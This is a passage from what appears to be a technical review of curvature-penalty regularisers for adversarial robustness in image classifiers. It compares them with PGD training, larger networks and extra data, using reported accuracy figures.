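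For a comparison in the other direction, Ma and colleagues trained networks with only the first-order part of their SOAR penalty, $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. Adding the second-order term lowered accuracy under the targeted attack on score differences from 27.56% to 18.25% at 8/255, but raised it from 46.91% to 52.64% at 4/255. PGD training beat both, with 38.99% at 8/255 and 60.11% at 4/255. The second-order term also raised clean accuracy by 22 points, so the networks differ in much more than curvature.

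Another control holds the number of search steps fixed. With two steps each, Qin and colleagues obtained 44.50% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from the linearity term alone and 0.0% from adversarial training. In this setting, the network became robust when the search looked for high nonlinearity instead of high loss. With one step, the linearity term gave only 1.6%. Like adversarial training, a penalty on the worst nonlinearity in the box fails if the search for it is too weak.

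If a curvature penalty helps mainly by keeping a weak attack effective, it should help little where the attack already works. The ImageNet results of Abad Rocamora and colleagues fit this prediction. At 2/255, plain FGSM training does not collapse, and it reached 42.61% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack, compared with 41.49% for ELLE-A. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM lowered robust accuracy from 44.54% to 42.20%. At 8/255, where FGSM does collapse, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised robust accuracy from 13.32% to 14.58%, although that difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

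None of these experiments lowers curvature while holding both the slope and the strength of the attack fixed. Li and Spratling's ten-step runs with the alignment penalty come closest. The penalty halved curvature, barely changed the slope and did not improve robust accuracy. This result and the ablation by Qin and colleagues suggest that lowering curvature further adds little robustness when training already uses a good attack.

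### Compared with larger networks and more data

Making a network larger can improve robustness as much as these penalties do, but it tends to raise curvature. Huang and colleagues trained 22-layer residual networks of different widths with PGD. The next table shows their accuracy under 20-step PGD and how much the gradient changes along the FGSM step.

| Parameters | PGD: robust accuracy | PGD: gradient change | With penalty: robust accuracy | With penalty: gradient change |
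|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 million | 38.3% | 0.282 | 40.8% | 0.245 |
| 6 million | 43.8% | 0.502 | 46.2% | 0.262 |
| 26 million | 44.0% | 0.504 | 47.7% | 0.319 |

The largest PGD-trained network has 5.7 points more robust accuracy than the smallest and nearly twice the gradient change. Adding the penalty to the largest network raises its robust accuracy by another 3.7 points and lowers its gradient change by more than a third. The smallest PGD-trained network still has a lower gradient change than the largest penalised one, but its robust accuracy is 9.4 points lower. Low curvature is therefore a poor guide to robustness across networks of different sizes, since a small network may have low curvature because it cannot fit the data well.

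Width also affects how much a low-curvature activation helps. Singla and colleagues found that a network with the $\beta = 1$ activation at four times the basic width performed as well as a ReLU network at fifteen times the basic width. Among the widest networks, the two activations reached about the same robust test error.

Extra training data can improve robustness about as much as lowering curvature does. In Li and Spratling's 2025 experiments, the network trained with extra data was about 6 points more robust than the PGD-trained network, although the two may have differed in other ways. Most of the curvature penalties improved robustness by less than 4 points over their own PGD baselines on CIFAR-10, and the single-step versions were less robust than those baselines under AutoAttack.
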